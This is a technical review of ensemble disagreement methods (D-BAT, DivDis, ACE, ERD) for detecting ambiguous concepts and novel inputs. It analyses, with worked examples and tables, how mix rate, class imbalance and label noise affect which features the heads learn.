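| Upper left | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Upper right | no | 1 | 0 |
| Lower left | no | 0 | 1 |

The hypothesis class consists of straight lines through the centre, each described by its angle β from the horizontal. The rival concept is the horizontal line (0 degrees) and the intended one is the vertical line (90 degrees). Every line between them fits all the source labels. Benoit and colleagues fix one classifier at the rival, and their Proposition 1 gives the line that a new classifier will find for each of two target sets. For DivDis they use a sequential version that also holds one head fixed, so that the comparison with D-BAT depends only on the losses.

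| Spurious ratio | Mix rate | New classifier with D-BAT | New classifier with sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | vertical line (intended concept) | diagonal line (a blend) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | horizontal line with its labels reversed | vertical line (intended concept) |

At a mix rate of 1, the target points fill only the two quadrants where the concepts conflict. The new classifier must label the upper right 1 and the lower left 0 to disagree with the rival there. Only the vertical line does this while fitting every source point, so D-BAT finds the intended concept. At a mix rate of 0.5, the target points fill the whole square, including the quadrants where the rival is correct. The only line that disagrees with the rival everywhere is the rival with its labels reversed, which mislabels every source point.

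Sequential DivDis favours a line that agrees with the rival on half of the target points. The vertical line does this at a mix rate of 0.5, but at a mix rate of 1 it disagrees with the rival on every target point, so its mutual information with the rival is at its maximum. A diagonal line that cuts both conflicting quadrants in half agrees with the rival on half of the points, so its mutual information is zero.

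The angle for mix rates between 0.5 and 1 follows from comparing areas. In the target sets that Benoit and colleagues construct, the upper half of the square contributes the whole upper right quadrant, with area 1, and a strip of the upper left with area (1 − m)/m, where m is the mix rate. The rival labels all of this 0. A line at angle β also labels the strip 0, together with a triangle of area ½ cot β to the right of the vertical axis. For the two classifiers to agree on half of the total area,

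(1 − m)/m + ½ cot β = 1/(2m), so cot β = (2m − 1)/m.

This gives 45 degrees at a mix rate of 1, about 56 degrees at 0.75 and 90 degrees at 0.5. All these lines fit the source data perfectly, so source accuracy would not reveal that the new classifier is a blend.

The result resolves part of a disagreement between the inventors of the two methods. Pagliardini and colleagues objected that minimising mutual information selects a diagonal boundary. Their example used only target points where the concepts conflict, which corresponds to a mix rate of 1. The toy target set of Lee and colleagues covers all four quadrants, and DivDis found both concepts on it.

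Benoit and colleagues checked the proposition by training linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. DivDis-Seq behaved as predicted. D-BAT's boundary turned gradually from the vertical towards the reversed rival as the spurious ratio rose from 0 to 0.5. The proof instead implies a jump as soon as the target set contains any ordinary points. A small neural network gave similar results, and with D-BAT it misclassified some of its training data at spurious ratios of 0.25 and 0.5.

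### How the weight on disagreement matters

The sudden jump comes from assuming that every predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1. If the classifiers agree on even one target point, the penalty is then −log 0, which is infinite, and no finite source loss can outweigh it. But under cross-entropy, predicting a wrong source label with probability 1 would also give an infinite loss. In practice the outcome depends on α, the weight on D-BAT's agreement penalty, and Benoit and colleagues say their conclusion holds only if α is large enough.

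A simple calculation shows how large. Suppose the fixed head is certain and correct on ordinary images such as a zero above a car, and the new head gives their correct label a probability p in both data sets. The source loss is −log p. Ordinary images make up a share 1 − m of the target set, and each has a penalty of −log(1 − p). The sum

−log p − α(1 − m) log(1 − p)

is smallest at p = 1/(1 + α(1 − m)). At a mix rate of 0.5, a weight of 1 gives p = 0.67, so the head keeps the correct label but becomes less confident. A weight of 5 gives p = 0.29, so the head reverses the label.

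This fits the advice of Pagliardini and colleagues to use smaller weights when the target set resembles the source data, because strong disagreement could force the second model into errors. The weights they used never exceeded 1. But a small weight also makes the new head more likely to keep following the digit.

### The correct answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one

The same problem can be worked out for the digit and vehicle images. If both labels are equally common under each concept, the pairs 0-and-car and 1-and-truck each have a frequency of (1 − m)/2 in the target set, and the two mixed pairs each have a frequency of m/2. Independent heads would produce each combination a quarter of the time. The mutual information between a perfect digit head and a perfect vehicle head is therefore

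MI = (1 − m) log(2(1 − m)) + m log(2m).

The next table gives this value, the average D-BAT penalty, and the ACE loss for a batch of 64 images with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 on the mix rate. The D-BAT and ACE figures are again for predictions made with probability 0.99. The ACE figures assume that each batch contains mixed pairs in their expected proportions. Mutual information is in nats (natural logarithms).

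| Mix rate | Mutual information | D-BAT penalty | ACE loss, bound 0.1 | ACE loss, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

These figures are for the correct pair of heads. The dataset detector's D-BAT penalty is 0.02 at every mix rate, so the correct vehicle head matches that penalty only at a mix rate of 1.

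With DivDis, the correct pair of heads has a mutual information of 0.37 at a mix rate of 0.1, because the heads disagree on only a tenth of the images. One head can reduce this to zero by following the vehicle on the mixed pairs and also mislabelling ordinary pairs that make up 40 percent of the target images, split evenly between the two labels. At a mix rate of 1, that head can reduce the mutual information to zero by following the digit on half of the mixed pairs.

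Whether training can find these wrong heads depends on the mix rate. When conflicts are too common for DivDis, the new head only has to give up part of the intended concept on mixed pairs. These never occur in the source data, so its source accuracy doesn't suffer. When conflicts are too rare, the new head has to mislabel ordinary pairs that closely resemble the source images, which lowers its source accuracy unless it finds some difference between the data sets. Among the lines in the square that fit all the source labels, for instance, the vertical one still has the lowest mutual information with the rival at any mix rate below 0.5, because no other line disagrees with the rival as often. A large network has many more ways than a line to treat similar images differently.

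If the heads have learned to disagree on ordinary pairs, a person reviewing the disputed images has to find the mixed pairs among false alarms. If the new head follows the digit on half of the mixed pairs, the heads agree on those images and the person misses the ambiguity in them. The share of disputed images also doesn't reliably estimate the mix rate, because a strong disagreement loss pushes that share towards one half with DivDis and towards one with D-BAT.

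### What happened on images

Benoit and colleagues varied the mix rate on the digit and vehicle images, using a small convolutional network (LeNet). They scored the best head on test images in which digits and vehicles were uncorrelated, with the vehicle as the correct answer. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Below a mix rate of 0.5, the accuracy of all the methods fell toward chance as the conflicts disappeared. Results were similar on images that pair digits with coats and dresses.

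The sweep's large weights on the disagreement loss, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis, probably did not cause the poor results, because larger weights generally gave better test accuracy. When Benoit and colleagues used labelled, uncorrelated validation images to choose the best weight for each mix rate, each method still did best at the same mix rate as before. Training more heads did not make up for an unsuitable mix rate either.

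D-BAT can still be useful at mix rates other than its best one. In their original tests, Pagliardini and colleagues chose the digit above each garment or vehicle at random, which gives a mix rate of 0.5, and D-BAT did far better than chance on both. Its accuracy on the vehicles was close to what Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis at the mix rate that suits DivDis, although the two groups used different set-ups.

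The effect was much weaker on photographs of celebrities, where the intended concept was hair colour and the rival concept was gender. The source data contained only blond women and dark-haired men. Benoit and colleagues report average test accuracy at three mix rates.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best where expected, but accuracy changed by less than two points between mix rates of 0.5 and 1. Removing all conflicts lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points. On these photographs, having some conflicts in the target set mattered far more than having the right number. Average accuracy can hide large errors on a small group such as blond men, so the figures may understate the effect.

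### ACE with a low and a high bound

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, on six data sets with three random seeds each. The data sets were a version of the square, two sets of paired images, bird photographs, celebrity faces, and pairs of sentences in which negation words predicted contradiction. They scored how well the two heads recovered both concepts, compared with ordinary training, and used test labels to match each head to a concept.

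As in the earlier sweep, DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its performance fell as conflicts became more common. ACE with a bound of 0.5 was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates.

The high bound fails at low mix rates because ACE selects 16 images for each pattern of disagreement in every batch of 64. At a mix rate of 0.1, a batch contains only about three images of each kind of mixed pair. The other 13 selected are ordinary images, on which a correct pair of heads should agree. The correct pair therefore has an ACE loss of 7.39. Gradually increasing the bound during training helped substantially, perhaps because the heads could learn from the real conflicts before ACE began to select ordinary images.

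The low bound has the opposite weakness, because ACE selects only three images per pattern even if the batch contains 32 of each. Two heads that disagree only on a few unusual trucks could therefore have the same low loss as a digit head and a vehicle head. This would explain why the low bound did relatively worse as conflicts became more common, though the sweep did not test this directly.

D-BAT's scores were low overall, and the mix rate may not be the only reason. Daniels and colleagues attribute the low scores to data sets in which neither concept is much simpler than the other. Ordinary training then tends to place the first boundary as far as possible from both groups of source points, so the boundary cuts through the conflicting groups, along the diagonal in the square. The first model therefore learns a blend of the two concepts, and a second model that contradicts it will usually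 learn another blend. Proposition 1 excludes this difficulty by assuming that the first classifier has learned exactly the rival concept.

### When the true concepts reach the lowest possible loss

Daniels and colleagues state the differences between the methods as three propositions about proper scoring. A disagreement loss is proper, in their sense, if the true pair of concepts reaches the lowest value that the loss can take. They prove that each loss is proper under exactly one condition:

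| Loss | Condition on the target set |
|---|---|
| DivDis | the mix rate equals the rate at which the concepts would conflict if they were independent |
| D-BAT | the mix rate is 1 |
| ACE | each pattern of conflict is at least as common as the bound set for it |

The DivDis loss reaches its minimum of zero only when the classifiers' predictions are independent. The D-BAT loss reaches its minimum only when the classifiers disagree on every image. The ACE loss reaches its minimum only when every selected image is a real conflict, so there must be enough conflicts of each kind to fill the selection.

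A method may still work when its proposition's condition does not hold, because the propositions compare the true concepts with every possible set of predictions, including ones that no available network would learn. If a network could follow only the digit or the vehicle, D-BAT would still choose the vehicle at a mix rate of 0.5, because a vehicle head's penalty of 1.97 is lower than the 3.92 for a second digit head. This may partly explain why D-BAT worked on randomly paired images.

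The ACE proof also assumes that the method selects from the whole data set, but in practice it selects from batches, whose composition varies. If the mix rate is 0.1, split evenly over the two patterns, more than a third of batches of 64 images contain fewer than three images of a given pattern. On those batches, ACE with a bound of 0.1 will train the heads to disagree on at least one ordinary image, even though the bound is correct for the whole data set.

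### Uneven classes move the best mix rate for DivDis

DivDis does best at a mix rate of 0.5 only when at least one of the two concepts divides the target set evenly. Let a be the share of target images with the label 1 under one concept, and b the share under the other. Independent concepts conflict at the rate

r* = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

If 10 percent of the digits are ones and 10 percent of the vehicles are trucks, independent labels would disagree on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 of the images, so the correct pair has zero mutual information at that mix rate. If 90 percent of the vehicles are trucks instead, the value is 0.82. When each head gives most images one label, the two heads often agree by chance if they favour the same label and rarely agree if they favour opposite ones.

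In the celebrity faces, a real example, the target set of Daniels and colleagues contains about 49 percent dark-haired women and 1 percent blond men at a mix rate of 0.5. Raising the mix rate adds more dark-haired women, which changes the label proportions and therefore r*.

| Actual mix rate | Mix rate at which hair colour and gender would be independent |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 |
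| 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 |

The condition for DivDis holds at a mix rate of about 0.75. It nearly holds even at a mix rate of 1, where 98 percent of the faces are dark-haired women, because each concept gives almost every face the same label. The mutual information of the correct pair is only about 0.10, compared with 0.69 for balanced classes. If the faces used by Benoit and colleagues had similar proportions, this would help explain why sequential DivDis lost so little accuracy there at a mix rate of 1.

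DivDis has an optional term that assumes certain label proportions. If the classes are uneven and the assumption is wrong, this term could also penalise the correct head. Lee and colleagues found that results on bird photographs depended little on this setting. When they set the assumed share to 0.1, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was still close to 80 percent.

Imbalance causes a different problem for ACE. A bound of 0.5, split evenly between the two conflict patterns, reserves 16 of 64 places for blond men, but a batch contains fewer than one on average. The overall mix rate satisfies the bound, but one pattern falls short of its share. For the unbalanced data sets, Daniels and colleagues therefore ranked both patterns in a single list and selected the most probable conflicts of either kind. The choice of method significantly affected performance, with a single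 list working better on unbalanced data and separate lists working better on balanced data. Users have to choose without knowing how the conflicts in an unlabelled set divide between the two patterns.

### Not knowing the mix rate

Benoit and colleagues suggest combining several disagreement losses according to an estimate of the spurious ratio, or collecting target data with a chosen ratio. For digits and vehicles, this would mean counting the mixed pairs or deliberately collecting more of them. Either is straightforward for someone who already knows the rival concept, but the detector is supposed to reveal that concept. ACE needs only a lower bound, which Daniels and colleagues propose inferring from validation loss, though too cautious a bound still worsened results in their sweep.

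The mix rate is also easy to change by accident. If 100 of 200 target images are mixed pairs, the mix rate is 0.5. Adding 800 ordinary zero-and-car and one-and-truck images lowers it to 0.1, even though all 100 mixed pairs remain.

At a mix rate of 0, no method that compares predictions can separate the concepts. The digit head and the vehicle head give the same answer on every source and target image, so any loss computed from their outputs is the same for both. The gradient penalties of Teney and colleagues could still find heads that rely on different parts of an image, but no label from either data set would indicate which head to keep. If the disagreement loss is strong enough to make the heads differ anyway, they must do so on images where the digit and the vehicle agree, so every disputed image is a false alarm.

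## Novelty detection with a contaminated unlabelled set

Even a target set with a suitable share of mixed pairs can contain images that are irrelevant to the ambiguity. Someone collecting new images for the digit and vehicle task might also gather ordinary zeros above cars, digits above frogs, and pictures too blurred to read easily. A disagreement loss can train the heads to make different predictions on any of these images.

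| Kind of target image | Example | Label if the digit counts | Label if the vehicle counts | Likely effect of forced disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pair | 0 above a truck | 0 | 1 | the heads reveal the ambiguity |
| Familiar | 0 above a car | 0 | 0 | false alarm, if the loss outweighs the source labels |
| Unseen class | 0 above a frog | 0 | none | alarm about novelty, and perhaps a missed concept |
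| Harder | blurred 0 above a car | 0 | 0 | false alarm |

Training the heads to disagree is hardest on familiar images, because the source data contain labelled images very like them. It is easier on images that are harder to classify, and ACE may even select these first. Suppose both heads classify by the digit. On a clear 0 above a truck, each gives label 0 a probability of 0.99, so the chance that head 1 outputs 0 and head 2 outputs 1 is about 0.01. On a blurred 0 above a car, each might give label 0 a probability of 0.6, and the same chance is 0.24. ACE selects images by this chance, so it would pick the image with the blurred 0 first.

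An image from an unseen class has no correct label, and the heads can differ on it in whatever way is easiest to learn. This can help find unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of models to tell 0s from 1s, with the digits 2 to 9 as the target set, then tested them on artificial blends and extrapolations of a 0 and a 1. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two digits, while D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain far from it. The amount of uncertainty there varied widely between runs, which Pagliardini and colleagues attribute to the many ways two models can differ.

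### An ensemble that looks for new classes

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, designed a method for finding unseen classes in a mixed unlabelled set. Their example is a hospital with a classifier for known diseases. Each week it collects a batch of unlabelled X-rays, some of which may show a new disease. The method, ERD (Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement), works as follows:

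1. Start with a classifier that already does well on the labelled data.
2. Pick one of the known labels and attach it to every unlabelled image, whatever the image shows.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on the labelled data and this artificially labelled set together. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out labelled images.
4. Repeat with a different artificial label for each member of the ensemble.
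5. Flag an image if the members' predictions are far enough apart on average.

The distance between two members is ½ Σ |pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)|, summed over the labels y. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 when the members put all their probability on different labels. Training uses no separate disagreement loss, because the artificial labels alone make the members disagree.

At first, the artificial labels have little effect on familiar images because the real labels outnumber them. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40,000 labelled images and 5,000 unlabelled images of the same classes, or about 4,000 labelled cats and 500 unlabelled ones. If a member with the artificial label "ship" makes the same prediction for every cat, its cross-entropy on the cats is lowest when it gives "ship" a probability of 500/4,500, or 0.11, so it still classifies them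 correctly. Images from an unseen class have no real labels to counteract the artificial one, so the same member can classify them as ships with near certainty, while a member with the artificial label "dog" will classify them as dogs.

If training continues, the network learns to tell individual unlabelled cats from labelled ones and starts to classify the unlabelled ones as ships. Other members classify them as dogs or trucks, so disagreement spreads to familiar images and causes false alarms. The same error on held-out cats lowers validation accuracy, and early stopping uses this drop as its signal. In an experiment with photographed house numbers, where the digits 0 to 4 were familiar and 5 to 9 were new, validation accuracy began to fall after seven rounds of fine-tuning. By then the network had fitted the artificial label on the new digits but not on most of the familiar ones.

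Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a network with one hidden layer. They assume that the images form tight clusters of similar size, each with a single true class and few wrong labels. After a certain number of training steps, the network fits all the labels except the wrong artificial ones. For ten classes, the proof allows at most about 3 percent of the labels in a cluster to be wrong. Among the cats in the example, 11 percent are wrong, so the proof does not cover that experiment, and the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

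The next table compares a three-member ERD ensemble with an ordinary ensemble of five. AUC measures how well the scores rank new images above familiar ones. The last column gives the share of familiar images that ERD flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the new ones.

| Familiar images | New images | AUC, ordinary ensemble | AUC, ERD | False alarms, ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |
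| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0% |
| House numbers 0–4 | House numbers 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 27% |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes | The other five | 0.80 | 0.89 | 43% |
| Fifty classes of CIFAR-100 | The other fifty | 0.78 | 0.81 | 59% |

ERD improved on the ordinary ensemble every time, but it still raised many false alarms when the new classes resembled the old. With the two halves of CIFAR-10, validation accuracy began to fall before the members had fitted the artificial labels on all the new images. Stopping training at that point leaves some new classes undetected, and stopping later adds false alarms. On a set of medical benchmarks, ERD had an average AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. But in one of these tests, on unseen diseases in chest X-rays, its AUC was 0.46, no better than chance.

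Detection performance also depends on how the members' predictions are combined. Țifrea and colleagues tested five ERD members with CIFAR-100 photographs as the familiar data and house numbers as the new data. Comparing the members' predictions in pairs gave an AUC of 1.00, but averaging their probabilities and measuring the entropy of the average gave only 0.36. Averaging loses the difference between members that contradict each other and members that all spread their probability over the same classes. If five members each put all their probability on a different class, the average has an entropy of log 5, or 1.61. A familiar image can score higher than this if every member divides its probability evenly among the same six classes, which gives an entropy of log 6, or 1.79.

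ERD needs at least a few examples of the new class in the unlabelled set, so it suits groups of new cases better than isolated ones. *LoD* (2025) describes a related detector that deliberately gives noisy labels to the unlabelled set and looks for differences in loss. Test sets can make detection too easy by including a large share of new images. *LoD* criticises an earlier test that mixed 25,000 familiar images with 300,000 new ones, and uses 25,000 of each. Its detector outperformed two leading methods on new images from data sets that had not contributed to the unlabelled set. This result is encouraging for novelty detection, but the tests did not include rival concepts.

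### Correct about novelty, wrong about ambiguity

In the digit and vehicle example, ERD has two members because there are two labels. One member uses the artificial label 0 and the other uses 1. If ERD worked perfectly, each member would keep the real labels on familiar images and give its artificial label to everything else, so the two would disagree only on unfamiliar images.

| Image | Digit | Vehicle | Member with label 0 | Member with label 1 |
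|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 above a car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 above a truck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 above a truck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 above a car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 above a car, at night | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 above a frog | 0 | none | 0 | 1 |

The members disagree on every mixed pair, so anyone who reviews the flagged images will find the ambiguity. But they disagree just as strongly about the car at night, which has the label 0 under both concepts. The alarm correctly detects that this picture is new, but a user who took it as a sign that the labels are ambiguous would be mistaken.

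Choosing a head doesn't help either. On mixed pairs, the member with label 0 always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 1. Neither has learned the digit or vehicle concept, so each is right half the time, whichever concept the labeller meant.

ERD could also miss the mixed pairs. Its members start from an ordinary classifier, which on this task relies on the digit and ignores the vehicle. Such a network would process a 0 above a truck like any other 0, so the label 1 on that image would act as a labelling error, and early stopping would prevent the network from fitting it. Both members would output 0, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so it might learn to use the truck before training stops, but Țifrea and colleagues did not test a case like this.

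Țifrea and colleagues also tested new images from known classes. CIFAR-10v2 is a later collection of photographs of the same ten classes, meant to match the original as closely as possible. ERD distinguished the two collections with an AUC of 0.76, and a version that trains its members from scratch reached 0.91. On mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ERD's average AUC was 0.96. All these scores were measured on the same unlabelled images that the members trained on. Țifrea and colleagues point out that users may not want an alarm for every such image, since a classifier may still label it correctly. For a detector of ambiguous concepts, an alarm caused only by a change of camera or a little blur is a false alarm.

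More recent methods still use disagreement to detect novelty. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several heads on their own predictions for an unlabelled set that contains outliers, which gives each head its own bias. A second loss makes those biases differ, and the method treats inputs with high disagreement as likely outliers. Given the same kind of disagreement, DivDis would ask a person about the labels. A system that discarded an image of a 0 above a truck as an outlier would lose an image that could settle what the labels mean.

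*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) creates harder images by giving each image a 30 percent chance of being blurred during training. All heads learn the correct labels of the clean images, while a disagreement term rewards different predictions on the blurred ones. This requires no outside data and may help to detect unfamiliar satellite images, which is the paper's aim. But blurring an image of a 0 above a car changes neither the digit nor the object, so it adds no mixed pairs, and a head can satisfy the disagreement term by responding to the blur.

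### Why the target set needs new combinations

D-BAT's theorem shows exactly what mixed pairs contribute. With the digit as the feature c and the vehicle as s, every target image in the proof is a mixed pair, and the agreement penalty becomes

½ [ −log p₂(0 | c = 1, s = 0) − log p₂(1 | c = 0, s = 1) ].

This is zero only if the second model gives both mixed pairs the vehicle's label. (The theorem's wording would also admit ordinary pairs with wrong labels into the target set, but the proof uses only mixed pairs.)

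If every target vehicle is replaced with a frog, the penalty determines what the second model should output for a 0 or a 1 above a frog. But no term in the loss involves a 0 above a truck, so the model's output for that image doesn't affect the loss. Whether the second model learns to recognise vehicles then depends on which solution the network learns most easily.

The loss is still lower for a model that follows the vehicle than for a copy of the first model, which follows the digit. If the first model is 99 percent certain, a copy has a penalty of 3.92 per image, while a vehicle model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 on frogs has a penalty of 0.69. But the penalty is only 0.02 for a model that follows the digit above vehicles and reverses it above frogs. This model is another dataset detector, which relies on frogs instead of darkness.

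Pagliardini and colleagues compared target images from the test distribution with those from elsewhere. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two models, selected using labelled validation images.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, target set from the test distribution | D-BAT, target set from elsewhere | Contents of the other target set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit above a vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% | digits above animals and other subjects |
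| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% | digits above other garments |
| Coloured digits | 12.3% or 27.1% | 90.2% | 90.1% | unseen digits in random colours |
| Tissue images | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% | images from another hospital |

The wrong target set reduced D-BAT's gain over ordinary training most on vehicles. D-BAT kept two thirds of that gain on tissue images and 86 percent on clothing. The difference between vehicles and clothing fits the theorem's condition. The clothing source images show coats and dresses, and the other garments include pullovers and shirts, which look much like coats. A digit above a pullover is therefore close to a new combination of familiar features, whereas a frog resembles neither a car nor a truck.

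The loss on coloured digits is small but probably not zero. The two results seem to show almost none, but they come from different tasks. For one of them, Pagliardini and colleagues kept the digits 5 to 9 for the target set and removed them from the training and test data, leaving five classes instead of ten. Ordinary training scored 27.1 percent on the five-class task and 12.3 percent on the ten-class task. D-BAT closed 86 percent of the gap between ordinary training and perfect accuracy on the five-class task, and 89 percent on the ten-class task.

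The number of classes may also explain why D-BAT worked so well. If the first model predicts one of five classes from colour, a second model that uses shape and guesses a class for each unfamiliar digit will disagree with it about four times in five. With two classes, it would disagree only about half the time. With more classes, a model that learns a real second concept can therefore disagree more often, even on images for which that concept has no correct answer.

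### Can models with different inputs make up for a poor target set?

One way to make the target set matter less is to build the difference into the models. Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, trained one model on the outlines in a photograph and another that used only small patches. They then used co-training, in which each model labels the unlabelled images and the most confident labels from both become training data for both.

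The task again used celebrity photographs with complete correlation, but gender was now the intended concept and hair colour the rival. The outline model could hardly detect hair colour, while the patch model relied heavily on it. Jain and colleagues tried one unlabelled set in which gender and hair colour were independent, and another of 2,000 blond women and 2,000 non-blond men, which contained no exceptions to the correlation.

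| Model | Labelled data only | Co-training, independent features | Co-training, no exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 80.9% | 89.6% | 82.2% |
| Small patches | 69.4% | 91.4% | 76.5% |
| New standard model trained on the resulting labels | – | 92.0% | 78.5% |

The patch model improved by seven points even when the set had no photographs of blond men. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the outline model's mistakes. When the outline model labelled a blond woman as a man, it gave the patch model an example that contradicted the link between blond hair and women.

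This shows that a target set without mixed examples can still be useful, but it does not fix the detector. Co-training makes the models more alike, so it doesn't warn the user of a problem. The final standard model, at 78.5 percent, was also less accurate than the outline model was before it was trained on any unlabelled images. Outlines worked because they remove colour, and a user who doesn't already suspect hair colour has no particular reason to choose them.

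### Generating the missing combinations

Another reply is to create the mixed images artificially. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues did this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023), using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They trained it only on source images in which all the features matched. In one data set, each shape always had the same colour. Partway through training, the model produced shapes in colours they had never had in the training images. They used 3,000 generated images as the target set for ensembles of 100 networks, with five different disagreement losses.

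The networks' outputs were nearly as diverse with generated images as with real mixed images, almost always within 5 percent on the diversity measures. Their use of features changed much less. For each feature, Scimeca and colleagues built a test set labelled by that feature alone, and judged that a network relied on the feature whose test set it classified best. Without a disagreement loss, every network relied on the easiest feature. The next table shows how many still did when trained with the mutual-information loss adapted from DivDis, and with whichever loss moved the most networks away from that feature.

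| Easiest feature | Mutual information, real images | Mutual information, generated images | Most effective loss, real images | Most effective loss, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a shape | 86% | 94% | 84% | 89% |
| Ethnicity of a face | 94% | 98% | 62% | 77% |
| Pale skin | 100% | 100% | 86% | 91% |

Networks with similarly diverse outputs thus differed in the features they relied on. With the most effective losses, 38 of the 100 networks gave up ethnicity as their main feature when the target images were real, but only 23 did so when the images were generated. Disagreement is evidence that labels are ambiguous only if the networks still fit those labels, and some of the disagreement came with a poorer fit to the source labels. The loss that moved nine networks away from pale skin lowered average accuracy on source-like validation images from 85.7 to 65.0 percent.

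Most of these results are poor even for real images, so the generator is not the only weakness. Having too little target data may be another. When Scimeca and colleagues used as many real mixed images as training images, the share of networks that moved away from ethnicity under the mutual-information loss rose from 6 to 24 percent.

The generator's training also has to stop at the right time. A generator stopped too early produces mostly noise, which a head can recognise without learning a new feature, and one stopped too late reproduces only the familiar combinations. Scimeca and colleagues located the useful period with a classifier trained on all combinations of shape and colour. They suggest that users could instead look for the point where the ensemble's diversity is high and its validation accuracy has fallen little. This requires no mixed images, but it relies on the same diversity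 measure that did not show how few networks had changed features.

They also used real images with the features in new combinations to set the strength of each disagreement loss. Generated images replaced these in the final training, but someone without any real images of this kind could not have repeated the whole procedure.

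## Ambiguous digits and wrong labels mistaken for rival concepts

Heads can also disagree because the labelled source data is faulty. The digit and vehicle images have clear digits and correct labels, but real collections contain digits that could be a 0 or a 1, and clear images with wrong labels. Both are label noise, and a detector raises a false alarm if it mistakes either for a conflict between concepts.

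### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

The usual way to separate these cases relies on entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. If M heads make the predictions p₁, …, p_M for an image and p̄ is their average, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + MI.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual heads represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. The remainder, the mutual information between the label and the choice of head, represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes this split as standard for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label.

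This mutual information describes a single image and is zero when all the heads make the same prediction. The mutual information in the DivDis loss instead compares two heads over a whole target set.

Suppose two heads both give the label 0 a probability of 0.5. Their average is also 0.5, so the total entropy and each head's entropy are both 0.69 nats, and the mutual information is zero. If one head instead gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average and the total entropy stay the same, but each head's entropy falls to 0.33 nats, which leaves 0.37 nats of mutual information. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for adjusting the confidence of ensembles, starts from the same contrast and calibrates the two parts of the total uncertainty separately.

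The next table applies the split to a digit head and a vehicle head that both behave ideally.

| Image | Digit head, probability of 0 | Vehicle head, probability of 0 | Total entropy | Average entropy of the heads | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 above a car, correct label | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0 above a car, wrong label | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Scrawl above an unrecognisable vehicle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
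| Scrawl above a clear car | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0 above a truck | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The mixed pair correctly stands out. The wrong label raises each head's source loss on that image from 0.11 to 2.30, but it doesn't show up in the split, which uses only the predictions. These results depend on the heads staying at 0.5 on scrawls and being unaffected by wrong labels.

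### Why real heads disagree about noise

A large network can memorise individual labels. Suppose the source data contain many similar scrawls, half labelled 0 and half labelled 1. A head that has memorised these labels will classify a new scrawl by whichever old ones it resembles, and this varies from head to head. If each of two heads gives a probability of 0.9 to what is in effect a random label, they disagree half the time. Their mutual information then averages 0.18 instead of zero, although no second concept is involved.

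A disagreement loss adds to the problem, because heads can disagree about noisy images without raising the source loss much. In a hypothetical example, if the labels on a certain kind of scrawl are evenly split, a head that outputs 0.5 has an average source loss of 0.69 nats on them. Moving to 0.9 raises this by 0.51, to 1.20. On clear zeros that are always labeled correctly, a head's loss is almost nothing when it is confident in the correct label, but 2.30 when it gives that label a probability of only 0.1. Disagreement about a clear image therefore raises the loss by more than four times as much.

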